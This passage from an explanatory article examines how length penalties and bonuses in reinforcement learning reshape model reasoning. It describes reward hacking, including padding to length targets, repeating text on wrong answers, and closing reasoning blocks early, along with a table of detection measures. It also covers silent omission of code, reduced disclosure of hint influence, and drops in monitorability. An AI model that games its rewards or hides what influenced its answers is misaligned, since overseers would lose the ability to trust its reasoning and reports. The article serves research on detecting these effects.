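| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,200 tokens | 0.94 | 0 |

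Under the second reward, a 600-token answer can't gain from padding. An answer that uses the whole budget earns only half the reward, because the budget is in the middle of the declining zone for any value of m. The effective limit is therefore somewhat lower than the number in the prompt.

The flat part also gives the policy no incentive to shorten an answer that already fits within the limit. If a problem needs 200 tokens and the policy writes 700, the extra 500 don't lower its reward. Adapting the limit to each prompt can cut some of these extra tokens. In the shopping system, replacing one fixed budget with a separate budget for each prompt reduced the median rationale from 42 tokens to 24, and quality rose by 1.2 points. But like HMPO's target, this budget tightens as the policy's responses get shorter. The system sets a minimum budget, and it needs the quality condition to keep the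 rationales from becoming too short to be useful.

A trainer can detect padding by giving the policy the same problems with several length targets and recording where the correct result first appears. If it appears after about 500 tokens whether the target is 1,000 or 3,000, the policy is probably not using the rest of the budget to solve the problem. Some of the later text may still be a useful check, so the trainer also needs to measure whether accuracy rises with the target.

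### Repetition under a length bonus

Some rewards deliberately favor longer responses. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep the length of reasoning stable during training. With a simple reward of 1 for each correct answer, two models wrote increasingly long responses until many exceeded the 16,000-token window, and accuracy fell.

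They designed a cosine reward that favors short correct answers but penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. The idea is that a policy should keep thinking when it is unlikely to be right. For a response of L tokens, the reward is

$$R=r_L+\tfrac12\,(r_0-r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where r_0 is the reward at zero length and r_L the reward as the length approaches the maximum. Each has one value for correct answers and another for wrong ones. (The paper's printed formula lists these two values in the opposite order, which would reverse the intended effect of length.) In the main experiments, the reward falls from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response that reaches the maximum gets −10.

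| Length, with a maximum of 14,336 tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under the maximum | 1 | 0 |
| 14,336 | −10 | −10 |

A policy can collect most of the bonus without solving anything, although correct answers always score higher than wrong ones and using the extra length to solve more problems would bring the highest reward. Stretching a wrong answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens gains 7.07 points, while stretching a correct one equally loses 0.71. If the extra text doesn't change the policy's chance of being correct, lengthening raises the expected reward whenever that chance is below 10/11, or about 91%. The expected gain is 6.3 points on a problem the policy solves 10% of the time and 0.8 on one it solves 80% of the time.

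The reward stabilized length and training accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a word Yeo and colleagues use as a rough sign of switching to another approach. They observed that the pressure toward longer text was greater when training accuracy was low, as expected from the formula.

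Their fix is an n-gram penalty, which subtracts 0.05 for every token in a 40-token sequence that has already appeared in the response. If the policy copies a 100-token passage word for word, the penalties add up to 5 points. The extra 100 tokens can improve the reward for a wrong answer by at most 0.11, so copying the passage lowers the total reward. In a comparison of two runs, the one with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and better test results.

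The repetition penalty applies to the repeated tokens, so the training signal marks where the policy went wrong. PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it, and a discount factor reduces the weight of distant ones. At a factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens later has 37% of its full weight. Yeo and colleagues varied this factor for the repetition penalty and kept the correctness reward undiscounted. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 55.7% with no discount, 58.0% with a factor of 0.999 and 57.8% with 0.99. These differences are small, and the ranking of the discount factors varied between tests.

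Discounting the correctness reward as heavily did much more harm. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both, MATH-500 accuracy was 47.9%, below the 50.4% before reinforcement learning. At that factor, steps taken a thousand tokens before a correct answer get almost no credit. The policy abandoned approaches quickly and wrote "alternatively" more often. The word had become rarer when the policy was repeating itself, so a change in its frequency is not a reliable sign of better reasoning.

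The n-gram penalty does not remove the incentive to lengthen wrong answers. A policy could repeat a passage in other words, or change one token in every 40, and still receive the length bonus. The penalty can also discourage legitimate repetition, such as copying a long expression between steps of a calculation. Removing the length bonus for wrong answers would eliminate the incentive, but the trainer would then need another way to keep length stable.

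### Signs of each exploit

A policy can exploit a length penalty or bonus while its average reward and average length still look good. More specific measurements, repeated throughout training, can distinguish these exploits from the removal of unnecessary text.

| Exploit | Cause | Measurement that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering without reasoning | The saved tokens earn more than the lost quality costs | Share of responses with reasoning, and quality on easy and hard prompts separately |
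| Closing the reasoning block early | The penalty covers only the block | Tokens before and after the end of the block, and their total |
| Lengthening the answer but not the reasoning | The scorer sees only the answer and favors length | Length of each part, and quality compared at similar answer lengths |
| Padding the reasoning to permit a longer answer | The penalty depends on the difference between the two lengths | Quality after cutting or replacing part of the reasoning |
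| Splitting or merging steps | The reward depends on the number or length of segments | Total tokens beside the segment count, with a second way of finding segments |
| Padding to a target | The reward is highest at an exact length | Position of the first correct result under several targets |
| Repeating text on hard questions | Wrong answers earn more when they are longer | Share of repeated text in wrong answers, including paraphrases |

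## What is lost when reasoning gets shorter

Even when a policy doesn't exploit a length penalty, the penalty can change more than the length of its reasoning. Lamparth and colleagues' small chat model, for example, became overconfident. Reasoning contains double checks and abandoned approaches, and sometimes a remark about what led to the answer. A length penalty counts the tokens in all of these equally, so experiments are needed to find out which ones the policy drops.

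### Accuracy at different lengths

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, compares policies that differ mainly in how strongly training penalized length. The researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, and one of them also on programming. They varied the strength of several penalties, including Arora and Zanette's reward and ALP, to get policies with different average lengths from each model.

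Accuracy often rose with length up to an intermediate value, then levelled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, where the best ALP policy scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response and the policy trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model also peaked at an intermediate length on all four mathematics tests and on programming. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, the policy without a penalty did as well as the best penalized one or slightly better. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, accuracy rose over the whole range of lengths for both Qwen models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length therefore depends on the problem, and for hard problems it may be longer than any response these policies produced.

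*Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that finished models, including the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, also have a different best length for each task. That evidence comes from natural variation in length. A model may write more because it is stuck, and then the extra length is a sign of trouble rather than the cause of the error. Training separate policies and giving them the same problems largely avoids this confound.

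To explain the peak, the researchers behind *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* sampled 16 or 64 responses to each problem and grouped them by final answer. Sample accuracy is the share of all responses that are correct. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. A third measure, mode leakage, is the average share of responses that give some other answer than the most common one:

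$$\text{leakage}=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big(1-p_q^{\text{mode}}\big)$$

Q is the set of problems, and p_q^mode is the share of responses to problem q that give the most common answer.

Suppose a policy with short reasoning solves one problem in 90% of attempts and a second in 30%. On the second problem, 40% of its attempts give the same wrong answer. Its sample accuracy is 60%, its mode accuracy 50% and its leakage 35%. A policy with longer reasoning solves the two problems in 70% and 45% of attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. Its sample accuracy is slightly lower, at 57.5%, but its mode accuracy is 100% and its leakage is 42.5%.

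The trained policies followed this pattern. Mode accuracy generally kept rising with length, even where sample accuracy had levelled off or fallen. Longer reasoning made the right answer the most common one on more problems, but more individual responses differed from that answer. Leakage was lowest at an intermediate length in three of the four main comparisons. Leakage was high for very short reasoning too, where often no answer dominated.

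The researchers conclude that this scatter accounts for the peak. That nearly restates the result, because it doesn't explain why longer reasoning scatters. Some of the longest responses may never end. These would have no final answer and would probably add to the leakage. The researchers doubled the testing limit from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 and the peak remained, which they take as evidence against truncation. But most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second, so the check doesn't rule out endless responses as a cause.

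The best length also depends on how people use the responses. The intermediate length is usually best for a single response. A user who samples many responses and takes the most common answer may gain from longer reasoning, though each response then uses more tokens.

Arora and Zanette's results show more of what happens when reasoning is shortest. The table gives accuracy and average length for their 7-billion-parameter model at each penalty strength.

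| Penalty α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 | 92.3%, 3,259 | 56.0%, 10,768 |
| 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

On GSM8K, cutting 40% of the tokens lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and cutting 92% lowered it by 11. GSM8K was the easiest test but lost the most accuracy, because the policy shortened its reasoning most there. The differences on the AIME are small enough to be due to chance.

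Some of the removed text was useless. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page, with digressions on binary numbers, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. After training with α = 0.4, it reasoned for three sentences.

### Skipped checks and omitted work

Performance on short mathematics problems is weak evidence of how well a model handles tasks that require it to go through a long text item by item. In informal experiments from early 2026, published online without peer review, researchers looked for side effects on such tasks after training Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, though they made only one attempt per problem.

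In one test, the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single misspelling, "independant". The original model answered correctly in 94% of attempts, by reciting the words one at a time and checking each. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the failures, the trained model considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors. When the prompt told it to work step by step, it went back to checking individual words, so it had kept the ability but changed its default approach.

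The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, with 100 attempts per model. This is suggestive, but the evidence comes from one text with one mistake. The comparison was with the untrained model, so training on mathematics, rather than the penalty, may have caused part of the drop.

A test of code editing included a policy trained without a length penalty. The model was given a class, which is a block of code containing several functions called methods, and told to turn one method into a standalone function and return the complete, working code. The most heavily compressed policy wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class. On two of the tasks, it often stopped just before the place where the extracted method had been and left out everything after that point.

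None of the omitted methods needed a change. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, performance fully recovered. They describe this as a nuanced form of laziness, in which the policy makes the essential changes and skips copying the rest. That description is generous, because replacing the old file with the new output would delete working code. An AI judge could not detect the omission from the reasoning, which contained no decision to leave anything out.

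### Refusals and ordinary conversation

The same experiments included 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception. An AI judge sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusals with an explanation, and terse refusals. Under the penalty, terse refusals rose by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points in all three models tested, and explained refusals fell. Full compliance and compliance with caveats changed little, and the direction varied by model.

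If a habit of brevity carried over from mathematics, we would expect the model's refusals to get shorter. Shorter refusals needn't make the model less safe, but a user with a legitimate purpose learns less from them about why the model refused.

The penalty did not seem to affect ordinary chat. On 100 requests from real users, a judge found similar rates of confident fabrication, confusion, inappropriate tone, and too much or too little information with and without the penalty. A sample of 100 would reveal a large deterioration but could easily miss a rise in one of these faults from, say, 10% to 15%.

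### Disclosure of what influenced an answer

People also read a model's reasoning to learn what its answer depended on. In a common test, the model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether that influence is stated in the reasoning.

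According to the researchers who ran the informal experiments, Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and found that a length penalty reduced disclosure of the hint. The later researchers tested the same models, but had an AI judge decide whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. By this measure, disclosure rose as the penalty got stronger. When they counted mentions instead, all but one of their results fell within the margin of error of the original ones.

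Both findings can be true because they define disclosure differently. Reasoning that includes the professor's view, followed by a plan to work independently, counts as a mention of the hint but not as an admission of relying on it. Suppose that before training, out of 100 answers that switched to the hinted option, 60 included a mention of the hint and 20 of those also included an admission of reliance. If the figures after training are 45 and 30, mentions have fallen by a quarter while admissions have risen by half.

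How often models mentioned the hint also depended heavily on its position, and the researchers had to try several positions before they could match the earlier figures. In their main tests, they put the hint in the middle of the question, where it changed the most answers.

They also found more admissions of reliance in Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, both of which they had trained themselves. This may be partly because short responses were already more likely to include such admissions. But about 59% of the increase under the strongest penalty remained after they adjusted for length, and they could not explain it. The penalized Qwen model was also more likely to say afterwards that the hint had been a significant input, even when it was reading reasoning written by the original model. It can't have been reporting on its own reasoning in that case, so this result may reflect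 a change in how it answers such questions.

These rates cover only answers that switched to the hinted option. A model that answers inconsistently will sometimes switch by chance, and its reasoning then has no influence to disclose. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used a measure that allows for this. An AI monitor reads the reasoning and flags responses that a cue seems to have influenced. Its score is

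$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{F}{E}\right)\sqrt{N_0N_1},\qquad E=\frac{P_1-P_0}{P_1}$$

P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of the suggested answer with and without the cue, so E estimates the share of suggested answers that the cue caused. F is the share of those answers that the monitor flags. N₀ is the share of responses the monitor leaves unflagged when there is no cue, and N₁ is the share it leaves unflagged when the model ignores the suggestion. If a cue raises the probability of the suggested answer from 20% to 60%, E is two thirds. A monitor that flags half of these answers, with N₀ = 0.95 and N₁ = 0.90, scores about 0.69.

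Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They pushed the models to reason more briefly in three ways: a hard token limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other rollouts. When the cue was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some reasoning was 70% shorter. Even very short reasoning tended to begin with a summary of the user's views.

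The results on medical questions were less reassuring. The cue was a sentence claiming that most colleagues or most doctors favoured a particular wrong answer. Scores usually fell by 0.1 or less, but with a 512-token target they fell by more than 0.2 in all three models. For Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Responses stopped showing the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the share of its responses that seemed to ignore it rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B cited the cue as confirmation of its own medical argument in 37% of cases, up from 11%. A keyword count would classify such a response as disclosing the influence, but a judge checking whether the answer relied on the cue would not.

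This is the opposite of the trend in the informal experiments. The definition can't explain the difference, since both tests looked for reliance and not mere mentions. Heavier compression can't explain it either. The informal experiments cut Qwen3-4B's output on mathematics to about 15% of its original length, which appears to be at least as large a reduction as the 512-token target produced, though the two figures come from different tasks. The penalties, cues and questions all differed, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

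Earlier studies also conflict. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on a monitor's success, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty reduced the monitor's success in toy tasks.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which fails the hint test by omitting the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account leaves out much of what a model computes. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the test was faithful by other measures. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning unfaithful, but a monitor looking for a particular influence still needs the reasoning to mention it. They also found that models mentioned the hint much more often when given larger budgets at inference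 time, which is some reason to expect fewer mentions under tight budgets.

It is still unclear whether a length penalty reduces disclosure. Mild compression seems to do little harm in these tests, and the evidence on heavy compression is mixed.

### Answers that no longer follow the reasoning

Reasoning can also help people predict how a model will treat similar cases. To measure this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave other language models a question and the trained model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, with and without its reasoning. If accuracy is a₀ without the reasoning and a₁ with it, the normalized gain is

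$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

For Olmo3-7B, the reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, a normalized gain of 38%. After training with the 512-token target, it raised accuracy only from 65.2% to 72.7%, a gain of 22%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method.

Missing explanations were only part of the reason the trained models' answers were hard to predict. The models also often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and an explanation can't make such answers predictable. In a diabetes task, the original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic group, about half for the prediabetic group and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still emphasized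 glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the loss to this inconsistency. Their estimates support this in most settings, but for Qwen3-4B with the two shorter targets, inconsistency explains only about a quarter of the loss.

Their measure of consistency, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, is the complement of mode leakage. For Olmo with the 512-token target, consistency fell from 91.9% to 84.7%, so leakage rose from 8.1% to 15.3%. This fits the higher leakage of the shortest policies in the mathematics experiments. But shorter reasoning may not be the cause, because Olmo lost the most consistency with the longest target, 3,000 tokens, and the experiments didn't include a model trained on the same problems without pressure on length. Some methods also shortened the reasoning without lowering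 the gain. Qwen3-8B's gain rose from 30% to 33% when the reward for being shorter than other rollouts cut its reasoning by 65%.

Some trained models also became easier to mislead. After training with the same reward, the claim about what most doctors diagnose raised Olmo's probability of giving the suggested wrong answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training. Training did not make users' opinions more influential.

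None of this covers agents that carry out long tasks, where monitoring may matter most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a test with hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete its tasks reliably enough.

### Legibility under tight budgets

A policy might also save tokens by developing a shorthand that works but people can't read. Another informal project, from late 2025, tried to produce such a shorthand in the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. The researchers used L1's exact-target reward with a penalty of 0.002 per token, almost seven times the original strength.

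Given a target of 10 tokens, the policy wrote about 270 and was 86.5% accurate, compared with 88.8% for a target of 500. With the 500-token target, it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. In a longer training run with a target of 50 tokens on every problem, it learned to hit the target exactly and mostly stopped doing useful calculation. This is unsurprising, because with a length penalty that strong, a guess of the right length can earn more reward on average than longer, more accurate reasoning.

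The researchers then tightened the budget gradually and stopped penalizing small misses. Responses settled at about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was sometimes incoherent but generally readable. The researchers found no good example of reasoning that was both illegible and useful, so in this model a tight budget eliminated useful calculation before it led the model to reason in code.

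That is mildly reassuring about token budgets, but it is weak evidence about larger models, which may be able to compress their reasoning further before accuracy suffers. The way a penalty counts length can also make reasoning harder to read. MacDermott and colleagues' models learned to reason in Chinese under the word-count penalty, presumably because Chinese text has no spaces between words, so the counter found few words. An English-speaking user could not follow this reasoning, though a monitor that reads Chinese still could.
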